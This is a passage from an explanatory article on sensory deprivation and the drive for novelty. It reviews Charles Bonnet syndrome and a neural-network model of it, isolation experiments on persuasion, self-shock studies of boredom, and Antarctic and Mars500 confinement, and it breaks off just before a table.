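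Charles Bonnet syndrome provides better evidence. People with this condition have lost some or all of their sight and see things that aren't there, although their minds are otherwise sound. The Swiss naturalist Charles Bonnet described it in 1760 in his 89-year-old grandfather, who saw men, women, birds and buildings and knew that they weren't real. *Beyond Hyperexcitability* (Altieri and Battaglini, 2026) cites an estimate that the syndrome affects about a fifth of people with significant visual impairment.

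These patients resemble the students who wore only the mask, except that their loss of vision can last for years. They can still talk to their families, listen to music and go out. Their hallucinations also tend to appear in the part of the visual field where they have lost sight. A process within the visual system easily explains this, because only the cells serving that part have lost their input. A shortage of novelty would affect the whole person, so it doesn't explain why the hallucinations tend to appear there.

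But increased excitability is unlikely to be the full explanation. Altieri and Battaglini note that most people who lose their sight never develop the syndrome, and that the images come and go even though the blindness is constant. They also cite a study by Bridge and colleagues, who compared visually impaired people with and without hallucinations. Between episodes, the two groups had similar levels of the main chemicals that excite and inhibit brain cells. This counts against a permanent imbalance like the one Marazziti and colleagues suggest deprivation may cause, but a brief imbalance during the hallucinations would fit the result.

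Altieri and Battaglini conclude that losing visual input is necessary but not sufficient for the syndrome. In their view, the brain normally combines signals from the eyes with its own predictions about what is there. When the signals become unreliable, they correct the predictions less well, and the person may see what the brain predicts. Social isolation may also raise the risk of the syndrome.

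### A network that restores its own activity

Reichert, Seriès and Storkey (2013), in *Charles Bonnet Syndrome*, built a computer model to see whether homeostatic plasticity could produce recognisable images as well as random activity. They used a deep Boltzmann machine, a network of simple units in layers. The bottom layer holds a picture. The higher layers learn to represent it and can also generate pictures of the same kind. Reichert and colleagues trained one network on simple shapes and another on handwritten digits.

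Each unit is either on or off at any moment. The probability that it is on is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(s + b)),

where s is the input from other units and b is the unit's bias, which sets how easily it turns on. After training, Reichert and colleagues recorded how often each unit was on when the network received normal pictures, and used this as the unit's target. They then blanked the input and repeatedly adjusted each bias:

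new b = old b + rate × (target activity − current activity).

Suppose a unit is normally on 20 per cent of the time but falls to 5 per cent when the pictures stop. With a rate of 0.1, the first adjustment adds 0.1 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 0.015 to its bias. This change is tiny, but the bias keeps rising for as long as the unit is less active than usual.

For a while, the higher layers represented nothing. Then recognisable shapes or digits appeared quite suddenly, and the units' activity began returning to normal faster. The delay resembles the hours or days that can pass between sudden blindness and a patient's first hallucination. When Reichert and colleagues blanked only half of the picture, the false shapes appeared only in that half, much as patients often see things in their blind areas.

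The model produced images after less adjustment when its input contained random specks than when it was blank. Reichert and colleagues suggest that real neurons can adapt only to a limited degree and may need some input, even just noise, to produce hallucinations. That would help explain why Doane's students stopped hallucinating in the dark, although the model did not simulate his experiment.

The same adjustment can also be useful. When Reichert and colleagues blacked out 65 per cent of each picture instead of all of it, the network represented the pictures badly at first, but almost as well as before once its units had adjusted. Hallucinations may therefore be a side effect of a process that helps people see when their eyesight is poor.

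The result most relevant to novelty came from showing the network one picture repeatedly. At first the higher layers represented it correctly, but later they represented shapes or digits that were not in the picture. The network's overall activity was normal or higher at the start, but the units that represented other things had been quieter than usual, and they became easier to excite. So unvaried input alone can make such a network generate varied content of its own.

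The model shows that the mechanism could work, but it doesn't show that human brains use it. Its pictures are far simpler than anything people see. Homeostatic plasticity also takes hours or days, so it can't explain what the army trainees saw after ten minutes or what one McGill student saw after half an hour. Those early images may be faint sensations that people normally ignore, while the scenes that appeared on the second or third day seem more likely to depend on slow changes in the brain.

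### Balance in neurons and motives in people

The rule for adjusting a unit's bias closely resembles the earlier model of a drive, since both respond to the difference between a target and the current level. This similarity might suggest that the network's false images are a sign of a drive for variety.

But a process can keep something in balance without the person wanting anything. In a dim room, the pupils widen and let in more light even if the person is happy in the dark, whereas someone who switches on a lamp wants more light. Homeostatic plasticity is like the widening of the pupils. In Reichert and colleagues' network, each unit responds only to its own activity, and the network cannot look for a new picture. A person with a drive for novelty would press a button, ask for a recording or leave the room.

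Even if the hallucinations come from changes in the visual system, they might still entertain a bored person and so reduce the wish for stimulation. If so, students who hallucinated early might have found the cubicle easier to bear.

Doane's figures give no sign that hallucinations made up for missing stimulation. Among the 18 earlier students, ten of the 12 who left within 80 hours had seen images by the 25th hour, while none of the six who stayed longer had seen any before the 34th. In Doane's own experiment, the nine students whom he counted as hallucinating stayed about 87 hours on average. The other four, including one who saw images only near the end, averaged about 98. These comparisons are weak because the groups were small and the students had agreed to different terms. Some students may also have found the images frightening rather than entertaining.

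A better test would combine Doane's method with Jones's button for coloured lights. The experimenter would record how often each volunteer pressed in the hours before and after first seeing images, and compare this with volunteers who had been in the cubicle just as long but had seen none. If the images satisfy a drive for novelty, those who see them should start to press less often.

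## Whether deprived people accept persuasion more readily

A drive for novelty could explain why a deprived person listens to arguments he would normally ignore, but not why he would believe them. In experiments on persuasion, deprived people fairly consistently listened more. Whether their beliefs also change more seems to depend on what they thought beforehand and whether they notice that someone is trying to influence them.

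### Talks about ghosts

The McGill group tested persuasion with talks about the supernatural, and Scott, Bexton, Heron and Doane published the results in 1959. As Myers and colleagues describe the procedure, each student spent 18 hours in isolation and then heard nine recorded talks in favour of ghosts, poltergeists and extrasensory perception. He could then request repeats, one talk at a time, as often as he liked. Control students heard the same talks in a bare, lighted room. Both groups filled in attitude scales before and after.

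*Conceptual and Environmental Complexity as Factors in Attitude Change* (Suedfeld, 1963) reports listening figures from Bexton's 1953 thesis. Nine of 14 deprived students asked to hear the material again, compared with two of 17 controls, even though Bexton paid the controls extra for each repeat. However, the deprived students had nothing else to do, while controls who kept listening gave up part of an ordinary day.

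Both groups came to believe more in psychic phenomena, so the talks had some effect even without deprivation. But the deprived students' beliefs changed considerably more, and they rated the subject as more interesting and important. According to Zubek, the change lasted at least two weeks.

The deprived students also heard the talks more often, so isolation may have made them easier to convince, or the extra repetition may have convinced them.

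Accounts also differ on what the students first believed. Suedfeld writes that a pilot study had found undergraduates at the university sceptical about such phenomena. Myers and colleagues call the students' initial attitudes surprisingly neutral, and quote Bexton's comment that most had read little about the evidence on either side. If they were neutral, the talks gave them an opinion on something they had hardly considered, which is much easier than changing a settled opinion.

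### Soldiers who already had an opinion

The army researchers at HumRRO wanted to know whether isolation would also help change an existing opinion. They chose attitudes to Turks and recorded two factual but one-sided messages of about three minutes each, one favourable and one unfavourable. They tried the method on 97 recruits who had not been isolated, and both messages changed opinions by similar amounts.

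In the main experiment, 45 soldiers heard a message after 48 hours in the dark rooms, and 64 controls heard one after two days of normal life. Each man heard whichever message opposed his original view, and for the next 75 minutes he could ask to hear it again as often as he wanted. The isolated men asked for more repeats, as the McGill students had, but their opinions changed no more than the controls' did.

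Myers and colleagues also divided the men by their scores on an army intelligence test. The table shows the average change towards the message, calculated here by weighting their reported subgroups equally.

| Intelligence score | Isolated men | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 1.8 | 4.9 |
| Lower | 4.3 | 4.6 |

The less intelligent isolated men changed their views about as much as the controls, while the more intelligent ones changed much less, so isolation may have made them harder to persuade. But the two isolated groups only tended to differ, and the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standards. Some of the groups must also have had only a few men.

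Zubek lists HumRRO's research on Turkey among the studies that confirmed the McGill effect, but its main experiment confirmed only that isolated people want to listen more.

### Students who had no opinion

Suedfeld, then a doctoral student at Princeton, suspected the soldiers had resisted because they already held views and could tell that someone was trying to change them. He also thought that walking around and replaying the tape might have made their deprivation less severe. He therefore looked for people who were neutral about Turks, told them the experiment was about learning, and played the message only once.

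He measured attitudes on three seven-point scales: good to bad, pleasant to unpleasant, and clean to dirty. Total scores could range from 3 (very favourable) to 21 (very unfavourable), with a midpoint of 12. Of 334 volunteers from Rutgers University, 240 scored between 9 and 15. He chose 60 of these and used a sentence-completion test to sort them into three groups of 20. "Concrete" thinkers tended to see a question from one side, "abstract" thinkers were better at combining several points of view, and the third group fell in between.

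Half of each group spent 24 hours lying in a dark, quiet room at Princeton. The others spent most of the day in the university library and the night in the laboratory basement. Near the end, everyone lay in a dark room and heard a strong argument in favour of Turks followed by a slightly weaker argument against them. Suedfeld reasoned that someone who could weigh both sides would hardly change his mind, while someone who could not would accept one side and reject the other. Lower scores in the table mean a more favourable opinion.

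| Style of thinking | Isolated: before and after | Controls: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 12.9 to 8.7 | 13.1 to 11.8 |
| Intermediate | 12.1 to 9.8 | 12.4 to 12.0 |
| Abstract | 12.3 to 11.3 | 12.1 to 12.8 |

On average, the isolated students became 2.5 points more favourable and the controls 0.3 points. Since everyone heard the message only once, repetition cannot explain the difference. Suedfeld kept a few students in reserve to replace any who asked to leave early, so the isolated group may have been somewhat hardier than the controls.

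Suedfeld concluded that isolation affects concrete thinkers most, but his experiment is weak evidence for this. After isolation, concrete thinkers' scores changed more than abstract thinkers' scores, but they also changed somewhat more without isolation. Isolation added 2.9 points of change for the concrete group, 1.9 for the intermediate group and 1.7 for the abstract group. With ten people per cell, he found in his own analysis that these differences were well within the range expected by chance. The experiment is good evidence that isolation made students easier to sway.

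### Learning to like or dislike a nationality

HumRRO's final experiment used paired words instead of argument. Isolated soldiers and controls, 124 in all, repeated pairs of words, which they thought they were memorising. For some men, "Greeks" always came with pleasant words such as "kind" and "happy", and "Armenians" with unpleasant ones such as "ugly" and "cruel". The others heard the reverse. Each nationality came up 28 times, and the men then rated both.

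Myers and colleagues measured how far each man had come to prefer the nationality paired with pleasant words, on a scale where zero meant no preference and 18 was the maximum. Among those who had not guessed the purpose, the isolated men averaged 2.7 and the controls 0.5. Most of this difference came from the less intelligent men, among whom the isolated group averaged 3.7 and the controls slightly below zero.

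Of the 114 men who later answered questions about the experiment, 31 had worked out its purpose. Among these, the word pairs had less effect on the isolated men than on the controls. This suggests isolated people can be quite resistant when they know someone is trying to influence them. However, the men reported their guesses only after their release, so some may have worked out the purpose after rating the nationalities.

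When the men rated the nationalities again after isolation, the isolated men's preferences had weakened slightly and the controls' had strengthened slightly, so the groups no longer differed significantly. Myers and colleagues could not explain why the difference did not last.

### Four explanations for the change in beliefs

Wanting to listen seems to be separate from being convinced. In the Turkey experiments, HumRRO's isolated soldiers listened more than the controls but did not change their minds more. Suedfeld's isolated students heard the message no more often than the controls, yet they changed their minds more. If people changed their minds only because they were hungry for information, those who listened more should also have changed more.

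Hunger for information explains the listening much better. If deprived people want information, they should listen to either side, and the isolated soldiers did ask for more of a message that contradicted their views. This hunger may also explain why Suedfeld's isolated students rated the passage more favourably. The concrete thinkers, whose attitudes changed most, liked it no more than the abstract thinkers did, which suggests that being persuaded wasn't the reason for the higher ratings. But the students rated the passage just after Suedfeld had come in and put on the light, so relief may have raised their ratings.

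Another possibility is that isolation makes people worse at judging arguments. This would explain why Suedfeld's isolated students seem to have weighed the two sides poorly. They recalled about 43 of the 72 points in the passage, compared with about 42 for the controls, so they had not missed the second argument. In a later review that Zubek summarises, Suedfeld proposed that deprivation does little harm to well-structured tasks, such as learning a list, but considerable harm to open-ended ones. After a day of sensory deprivation, for instance, people asked to make up a detailed story told one at least a third shorter than before. Judging an argument is more open-ended than remembering it, so if Suedfeld is right, deprivation should impair judgment more than recall.

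This explanation fits the more intelligent soldiers less well, since they seem to have become more resistant to persuasion in isolation. If isolation impairs judgement, deprived people should also be less able to tell good arguments from bad ones. An experimenter could test this by giving some volunteers strong arguments and others weak ones for the same claim. Isolation should make the weak arguments more persuasive by a larger margin than the strong ones.

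Isolation might also make people more suggestible in general, so that they respond more even to suggestions that involve no argument. Suedfeld cites studies in which isolated people responded more when an experimenter suggested that they were swaying or that an arm was rising, but adds that the evidence is inconsistent. In another HumRRO experiment, soldiers made simple perceptual judgements under unspoken pressure to agree with a group. Among the isolated men, 82 per cent of the less intelligent conformed more than the typical soldier did, compared with 36 per cent of the more intelligent. The controls conformed at about the same rate whatever their intelligence. Isolation may therefore make some people more suggestible, but apparently not everyone.

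If isolation makes people more suggestible in general, messages on opposite sides should also persuade them equally well. HumRRO found no reliable difference between its favourable and unfavourable messages, but isolation did not increase the effect of either. Suedfeld always put the favourable argument first and made it stronger, so his students may have been swayed by its position, its quality or both. Reversing the order for half the students would have helped to separate the two effects.

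Some evidence suggests that deprived people don't change their answers to please the experimenter. If they did, they should change most when they can tell what he wants, but the isolated soldiers who saw the purpose of the word pairs did the reverse. Suedfeld told his students that he was testing their memory, which gave them less reason to think he cared about their opinion of Turks. Deprived people are also often in no mood to please anyone. In HumRRO's first small study, some of the staff in isolation shouted expletives and hit the microphone, and Zubek reports that McGill students became irritable with the experimenters.

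A wish to please the experimenters is a more plausible explanation of the McGill result, since nine talks on one side of a question made their hopes fairly obvious. The change in belief lasted two weeks, which suggests more than politeness, though the students may also have wanted to stay consistent with their earlier answers.

Myers combined several of these ideas and suggested that deprivation makes a message more powerful, but that people resist when they notice an attempt to manipulate them. This would explain why isolation increased persuasion in neutral students who thought they were learning a passage, but not in soldiers who heard their own opinions contradicted. It is the best summary of the results so far, although Myers proposed it after seeing many of them. An experiment to test it would separately vary people's initial opinions and how obvious the attempt to persuade them is.

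### Messages that people want to hear

Resistance should matter less when people welcome the message. In 1961 Gibby and Adams kept psychiatric patients in darkness and silence for four hours, then played them a 14-minute tape suggesting that they were more likeable and worthwhile than they thought. According to Suedfeld, the patients rated themselves more favourably afterwards and improved more than patients who had only the tape, only the isolation, or neither. However, they may have found it easy to agree with a compliment.

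In the 1970s Suedfeld and Ikard used REST with smokers who wanted to quit, having them spend 24 hours in a dark, quiet room with or without recorded messages about smoking. Smokers who had been through REST later smoked less than comparison smokers, but the messages seemed to add little. If so, persuasion was not the main reason for the benefit. A day in the dark also interrupts smokers' routines and gets them through 24 hours without a cigarette. People who sign up for such a programme already want to change, so its success is weak evidence about whether isolation can persuade people against their will.

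### How far this is from brainwashing

The experiments showed that isolation can somewhat influence opinions, but the changes were far smaller than the ones in prisoners that had alarmed Hebb's sponsors.

In Suedfeld's experiment, isolated students' opinions moved from neutral to mildly favourable, a change of less than one step on each seven-point scale. He measured their opinions within minutes of the message and did not test them again. The change found at McGill reportedly lasted two weeks. In HumRRO's word-pair experiment, the isolated men kept most of their new preferences after release, but they no longer differed significantly from the controls.

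None of these experiments tried to change a belief that mattered much to the people who held it. Soldiers with extreme opinions of Turks changed their views more than those with moderate ones, but this was also true of the controls, probably because extreme scores could shift further. Suedfeld thought sensory deprivation was unlikely to change strong attitudes on important subjects. He also pointed out that, unlike prisoners, his volunteers could leave at any time and suffered no physical hardship.

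Official summaries sometimes claimed more than the results showed. HumRRO's 1966 report lists "increased susceptibility to influence" among the effects of four days of isolation, but does not repeat there that its propaganda test found no such increase. Zubek wrote in 1972 that all the evidence pointed to a marked increase in suggestibility, but that researchers knew little about what governed it.

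According to Suedfeld, even among American prisoners of war in Korea, very few could be said to have changed their attitudes. He notes that "collaboration" in studies of these men meant going along with what their captors wanted.

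## Whether people choose pain over having nothing to do

A very hungry person will eat food they normally dislike. If people have a drive for novelty, someone severely deprived of it might likewise choose an unpleasant experience over none. HumRRO's isolated soldiers did something similar when they asked to hear more of the messages they disagreed with, but listening to a tape causes very little discomfort.

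Psychologists have since tested whether people will choose pain over having nothing to do, usually by giving volunteers a button that gives them an electric shock. Many people press it, and they press it more during a monotonous film than during an interesting one. Some of them probably press it partly out of curiosity about the shock, and most people choose something pleasant when they can.

### A shock button in an empty room

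*Challenges of the disengaged mind* (Wilson et al., 2014) reports 11 studies of people with nothing to do but think. In most of them, students spent 6 to 15 minutes alone in a bare room without phones or pens. They had to stay awake and in their seats, and entertain themselves with their thoughts. In the first six studies, their average enjoyment rating was 5.1 on a nine-point scale.

People enjoyed ordinary activities much more than only thinking. In one study done at home, 15 people who only thought rated their enjoyment at 3.2, while 15 who could read, listen to music or browse the web rated theirs at 6.9. The gap is about 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large, but the sample was small.

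In the shock study, 55 students first tried several pleasant and unpleasant experiences, including a mild shock. They said how much of an imaginary five dollars they would pay to repeat or avoid each one. They then spent 15 minutes alone with their thoughts, in reach of a button that gave the same shock. The experimenters told them that pressing it was entirely their choice. The table covers the 42 students who had said they would pay to avoid another shock.

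| | Students | Took at least one shock | Average number of shocks | Most shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 18 | 12 (67%) | 1.5, leaving out one man | 190, then 4 |
| Women | 24 | 6 (25%) | 1.0 | 9 |

The man who took 190 shocks pressed the button about once every five seconds. The other 41 students averaged 1.2 shocks in 15 minutes.

Wilson and colleagues concluded that many students shocked themselves because they found being alone with their thoughts so unpleasant. But the study had no comparison group with both the shock button and something interesting to do, so it cannot show that idleness made the students press the button. Some of them might have pressed it even if they had had a good book to read.

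### Whether they were only curious

*Is thinking really aversive?* (Fox, Thompson and colleagues, 2014) argued that the students had not found thinking unpleasant. The midpoint of the enjoyment scale was labelled "somewhat enjoyable", so an average near the middle means mild enjoyment. The shock was not very unpleasant either. The 42 students gave it an average rating of 4.1 on a nine-point scale where 5 was neutral.

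The students' own explanations also suggested curiosity. Of the 18 who pressed the button, 14 mentioned an interest in the shock or its effects, and only four mentioned boredom. Twelve described pleasant thoughts, such as thoughts of friends or beach holidays, and none described distressing ones.

Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) replied in *Would you fund this movie?* that curiosity could not be the whole explanation, because everyone had already felt the shock and wanted to avoid another. They added that people often make up reasons for their behaviour afterwards. They also noted that 32 to 54 per cent of participants, depending on the study, admitted to breaking the rules by doing something else, such as using their phones.

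Fox and colleagues noted that students who shocked themselves enjoyed the session as much as those who did not. Wilson and colleagues replied that the students rated the whole session, including any shocks. If the shocks relieved boredom, the two groups might well give similar ratings, so the ratings do not support either side.

Their reply about curiosity is weaker. Someone who has felt one shock still doesn't know whether the next will hurt as much, and one student reported pressing the button to find out. Such curiosity is a wish for something new, but it need not come from a lack of stimulation. In Berlyne's terms, it is specific rather than diversive exploration.

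### Four experiments in Würzburg

In *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, Eder, Maas and colleagues (2022) repeated the study with several kinds of shock. One button gave a "familiar" shock, set 30 per cent above the current that each person had called slightly painful. Other buttons gave a weaker shock, a stronger one, or one of random strength.

| Experiment | People | Buttons | Felt every kind of shock beforehand | Took at least one shock | Median number of shocks |
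|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | Familiar, weaker, stronger, random | No | 89% | 10 |
| 2 | 59 | Familiar, weaker, stronger, random | Yes | 80% | 22 |
| 3 | 34 | Familiar, weaker, stronger, no shock | Yes | 88% | 28 |
| 4 | 91 | Familiar only | Yes | 59% | 1 |

People had 15 minutes with the buttons in the first three experiments and six minutes in the last. In each of the four, more people pressed than in Wilson's study, although the shocks were probably stronger.

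Eder and colleagues thought that if people pressed out of curiosity, fewer should do so after trying every shock. The share fell from 89 to 80 per cent, which they report as statistically significant. However, they seem to have treated the 89 per cent as exact in their test, though it came from only 70 people. Allowing for chance in both groups, the drop is about 1.4 standard errors, which is not significant by the usual standard. The median number of shocks also more than doubled, which is hard to explain if trying the shocks had satisfied people's curiosity. Eder acknowledges in PsyPost's *People shock themselves to avoid thinking? New research suggests otherwise* that the experiments were not designed to test the curiosity explanation fairly.

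The timing of the presses is better evidence against a growing need for stimulation. People waited only 47 seconds on average before first pressing a button in the third experiment, and 29 seconds in the fourth. They pressed most in the first few minutes and less after that. A drive for novelty should produce the opposite pattern, and even Hebb's students were content for the first few hours. The drive may still be compatible with the decline, because a repeated shock soon stops being new, but that doesn't explain why people started so soon.

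Participants may have made some of the early presses because they assumed the experimenter wanted them to, an easy assumption to make in a nearly empty room with electrodes on one arm and labelled buttons under the other hand. Eder and colleagues discarded data from five people who had not properly understood that pressing was optional. Others may have understood this but still felt they ought to try the buttons.

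In the fourth experiment, Eder and colleagues tested whether people press to escape their thoughts. One group listed eight pleasant topics and another listed eight unpleasant ones, and each person then saw their own topics one at a time. A third group got no topics. Slightly more people pressed in the unpleasant group, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Unpleasant thoughts therefore don't seem to be the main reason for pressing, although groups of about 30 are too small to rule out a modest effect.

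### Monotony compared with sadness and anger

The best evidence that monotony itself matters comes from experiments in which everyone has the button but only some people are bored. Havermans and colleagues ran two of these for *Eating and inflicting pain out of boredom* (2015). In both, 30 participants attended two one-hour sessions, watching a documentary in one and a single clip from it repeatedly in the other. According to Discover's *Why do we eat when we're bored?*, the clip showed 85 seconds of indoor tennis, so they would have seen it about 42 times.

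In one experiment, people could eat chocolates during the films, and in the other, they could give themselves shocks. They ate more chocolate and took more shocks during the repeated clip. Because each person watched both films, differences in personality cannot explain the result. Havermans and colleagues concluded that bored people want to escape monotony more than they want something enjoyable.

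People might also shock themselves to cope with any bad mood. Nederkoorn and colleagues tested this in *Self-inflicted pain out of boredom* (2016) by showing 69 people a monotonous, sad or neutral film. The bored group gave themselves more and stronger shocks than the other groups, while sadness made no difference. The sad and bored groups felt about equally bad, so a bad mood alone does not seem to explain the shocks.

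Boredom had moderate to large effects in the film experiments by Havermans and Nederkoorn. The usual measure of effect size is partial eta squared, the share of the variation in an outcome that a condition accounts for after setting aside other measured influences. The reported values for boredom, and for its combination with a history of self-injury, ranged from 0.13 to 0.41.

Nederkoorn's laboratory in Maastricht later compared boredom with anger. Of 146 people, some watched 42 minutes of a documentary, some watched 36 seconds of it about 70 times, and some watched part of the film *12 Years a Slave*. The bored group took more shocks once the researchers had adjusted the figures for three people who pressed far more than anyone else in their groups, but none of the differences was significant in the original figures. The most extreme of the three was watching the 42-minute documentary,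 so boredom is not the only reason people press a shock button repeatedly.

The film experiments control fairly well for curiosity about the button, because the button was equally new to every group. But an interesting or upsetting film also holds people's attention. Monotony may make shocks more attractive, or people with something to watch may forget about the button, and these designs cannot separate the two explanations.

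### Who finds idle minutes hardest

If people shock themselves for novelty, those who like intense new experiences should do it most. Wilson and colleagues suggested that more men than women shocked themselves because men tend to seek such experiences more. But Eder and colleagues found no significant difference between 81 men and 173 women. In Havermans's experiment, neither sensation seeking nor a tendency to get bored predicted the number or strength of the shocks people took. A history of self-injury predicted more shocks in the first 15 minutes of Nederkoorn's experiment, but not over the full hour.

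Results from questionnaires about people's needs are similarly mixed. Krpan had 519 American adults sit in a chair and do nothing but think. People with a stronger need for material things tended to have a worse experience, though this finding is tentative. The needs for company and for new sensations were instead linked to a worse time under COVID-19 restrictions, which lasted far longer. However, Krpan also cites early research in which people with a high need for stimulation looked at more pictures during a short period of isolation and found the isolation more disturbing. A few idle minutes may be too short to reveal much about a need for novelty, since people arrive with habits such as checking their phones.

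### Offering something better than a shock

In most of these experiments, people could choose only between shocks and more monotony. Eder and colleagues added a button that did nothing, yet 88 per cent of people still shocked themselves. Eder and colleagues took this as evidence that people don't shock themselves only for distraction, since the harmless button offered a distraction without pain. But a button that does nothing offers little distraction and no new sensation. People pressed for the weakest shock more than for either of the stronger ones, so they seem to have preferred less pain when they could still feel something.

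The Maastricht laboratory offered 129 students a more attractive alternative. For 15 minutes, they typed the same word over and over, described their journey to university, or wrote about a time when they had been very angry. They could play four seconds of birdsong or of a screaming pig whenever they liked. They had heard both sounds beforehand and rated the birdsong at 81 out of 100 for pleasantness and the pig at 12. The averages in the table are calculated from the reported differences between groups.

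| Writing task | Students | Times they played the pig | Times they played the birdsong | Pig's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same word repeatedly | 43 | 7.6 | 22.2 | 25% |
| The journey to university | 41 | 2.3 | 8.8 | 21% |
| An angry memory | 45 | 3.6 | 5.8 | 38% |

Bored students chose the unpleasant sound even when a pleasant one was available. They played the pig sound about three times as often as the students who described their journey, but they also played the birdsong about two and a half times as often, so the pig sound's share of plays hardly changed. Boredom seems to have made students want more sounds of both kinds, without shifting their preference much toward unpleasant ones. It also had a larger effect on how often they played the birdsong (partial eta squared of 0.25) than on how often they played the pig sound (0.08).

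A wish for variety could explain why bored students played the pig sound at all. Someone who has just heard the same birds ten times may want to hear anything else. Typing one word also takes less thought than describing a memory, so the bored students had more attention left for the sounds.

Research by Shane Bench and Heather Lench suggests that bored people will accept something unpleasant if it is new. *The meaning of boredom* (Lench, 2016) describes an experiment in which bored participants chose which pictures to see next. They preferred new pictures to familiar ones, even when the new pictures were unpleasant, such as pictures of cockroaches, and the familiar ones were pleasant.

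Bench uses "novel" loosely, though, to mean something that feels different from a person's current state, even if it isn't completely new (PsyPost, *Boredom drives people to seek new experiences even when they're unpleasant*). In a Texas A&M University (2025) article about their work, Lench likewise says that bored people want change, even unpleasant change. These findings support a drive for change at least as well as a drive for new information. The unpleasantness was also very mild, since a picture of a cockroach is easy to look away from.

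### From a mild shock to a drastic act

Danckert (2023) writes that boredom is so unpleasant that people seem to seek anything to relieve it, even things that harm them. The shock experiments support a much weaker claim. If Danckert's claim were generally true, a long enough period of monotony might lead someone to do something dangerous just to make something happen.

Most people in Wilson's study stopped after one or two shocks or never took any, and in Würzburg people pressed less as time went on. A few kept going, including one person who pressed 605 times in 15 minutes. Eder and colleagues suggest that such people may be testing how much they can stand. That motive differs from a need for novelty and could appear in someone who isn't bored.

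In the film experiments, people gave themselves more shocks when the film was more monotonous, but these experiments compared only a dull film with more engaging ones. To show that people accept more pain as monotony gets worse, researchers would need to test several degrees of monotony or several lengths of time. The stronger shocks that bored people chose are also hard to interpret. In the anger experiment, the current started at 0.5 milliamperes and could rise by at most 0.5 milliamperes with each shock, so nobody could reach 5 milliamperes in fewer than ten presses. People who press more often have more chances to reach a high current, even if they do not particularly want a stronger shock.

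According to the British Psychological Society, Nederkoorn's team suggested that boredom may affect prisoners in solitary confinement, who are more likely to harm themselves, as it affected students within an hour. That is possible, but prisoners have many other reasons for distress. The students also knew that the boredom would soon end and that a university had judged the shocks safe. The students in Wilson's study had said they would pay no more than five dollars to avoid another shock, so their choices show only that 15 idle minutes can be enough to make people accept a shock they mildly dislike.

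A person can also try a shock once, find out what it feels like and stop, whereas someone who sets fire to a building cannot undo it. People who accept a brief, safe pain out of boredom may still refuse anything dangerous or irreversible, however bored they get. No experimenter could ethically test this by keeping volunteers bored for months and then offering them something dangerous or irreversible to do.

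## Antarctic winters and simulated space missions

Some jobs come fairly close to keeping people bored for most of a year, which no laboratory would do to volunteers. Crews at Antarctic stations spend the winter with the same few people in the same few rooms, and volunteers for simulated Mars missions have lived in sealed buildings for up to 17 months. Psychologists call such a setting an isolated and confined environment. These crews still have light, work and company, so they aren't deprived in the way the McGill students or HumRRO's soldiers were.

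Such long stays can help distinguish a drive for novelty from adaptation. If an unmet need for novelty keeps growing, crews should search harder for new things as the months pass, but if they adapt and come to need less novelty, they should search less. Most crews seem to become less active and less enthusiastic without becoming very distressed, which fits adaptation somewhat better. However, researchers have mostly measured how crews felt and slept, and have rarely measured what they wanted.

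### A winter at Concordia

Concordia is a French-Italian research station on the Antarctic plateau, 1,000 km from the coast. The average temperature is −51°C, and no one can arrive or leave between February and November because of the cold and darkness. In 2009 the sun did not rise from 4 May to 10 August, according to *Chronic Artificial Blue-Enriched White Light Is an Effective Countermeasure*.

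*Psychological Hibernation in Antarctica* (Sandal, van de Vijver and Smith, 2018) describes the daily life of winter crews of about 15 people, including scientists, technicians, a cook, a plumber and a doctor. They have their own bedrooms, a gym, and rooms for music and videos, but they hardly ever go outside and their days can be very repetitive. The crews studied had a satellite telephone and limited email, but no internet.

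A winter crew sees no new places or people but still has company and useful work. Its members volunteered, but unlike the McGill students, they cannot quit. Researchers therefore cannot count early departures and have to rely on questionnaires, sleep records and medical diagnoses.

Lawrence Palinkas, an American anthropologist, has studied Antarctic crews since the 1980s. He and his colleagues found that about 5 per cent of the 313 people they assessed after winters at two American stations had a psychiatric disorder. Sandal and colleagues, citing Palinkas among others, report that low mood, trouble adjusting and poor sleep make up 60 per cent of all diagnoses in Antarctica. Many more people have milder symptoms, which researchers call the winter-over syndrome. In *Psychological factors in exceptional, extreme and torturous environments*, Leach (2016) lists depression, irritability, poor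 concentration, withdrawal and hostility among these symptoms and notes that they reach clinical levels in very few cases. However, stations screen applicants, so the same winter might affect unselected people more.

Some of these symptoms probably have little to do with monotony. The body clock depends on daylight. *Sleep, napping and alertness during an overwintering mission at Belgrano II* found that 13 men at an Argentine station slept less during the dark months and took longer naps. Cold alters thyroid hormones in ways that researchers have linked to low mood. Concordia also has thin air, because it stands more than 3,200 metres above sea level. In *Living on the edge*, which draws on 24 interviews with people who had lived in polar or simulated space settings, those from Concordia had the worst complaints about sleep.

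Loneliness also affects people in isolation, even when they live with a dozen colleagues. Krpan cites a study of Antarctic stations in which people who wanted company more were lonelier, and lonelier people had worse moods and more trouble thinking.

### Six men in a mock spacecraft

Simulated space missions isolate crews without the cold, thin air and polar night of an Antarctic winter. The longest, Mars500, confined six men to connected modules in Moscow from June 2010 to November 2011. Three were Russian, two came from the European Space Agency and one came from China. They did maintenance, took part in experiments, exercised, and simulated a Mars landing halfway through. They could leave at any time, but all six stayed for the full 520 days.

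In *Mars 520-d mission simulation reveals protracted crew hypokinesis and alterations of sleep*, Basner, Dinges and colleagues tracked the men with wrist devices that recorded movement and light every minute. The men became steadily less active, with the steepest drop in the first three months, when their workload was also falling. In the last quarter of the mission, each man was active for about 1.1 hours less per day than in the first, and he spent roughly half of that time asleep and half resting awake.

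The average light level while the men were active also fell by about a quarter over time, although they controlled the lamps. They may have spent more time in their bedrooms, which were among the few places without cameras, but there is no sign that they tried to make their surroundings brighter or livelier.

These results seem to be evidence against a growing search for stimulation, but inactivity doesn't prove that a need has weakened. In an experiment at the University of Minnesota in the 1940s, men on a starvation diet became listless while thinking about food more and more. People severely deprived of novelty might likewise lie on their beds because they have nothing worth getting up for.

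In the last 20 days the men suddenly became more active and slept less, although their workload had not risen. Mission managers attributed this to anticipation of the end. The men reversed their earlier slowdown before anything new arrived, and expectation explains that better than either a shortage of novelty or a lasting drop in the need for it.

The six men also reacted very differently from one another. The table gives ratings from *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission* (Basner, Dinges and colleagues, 2014), averaged over the mission and rounded. All scales run from 0 to 100. The fifth column gives each man's score on a test, taken before the mission, of how far people present themselves in a flattering light.

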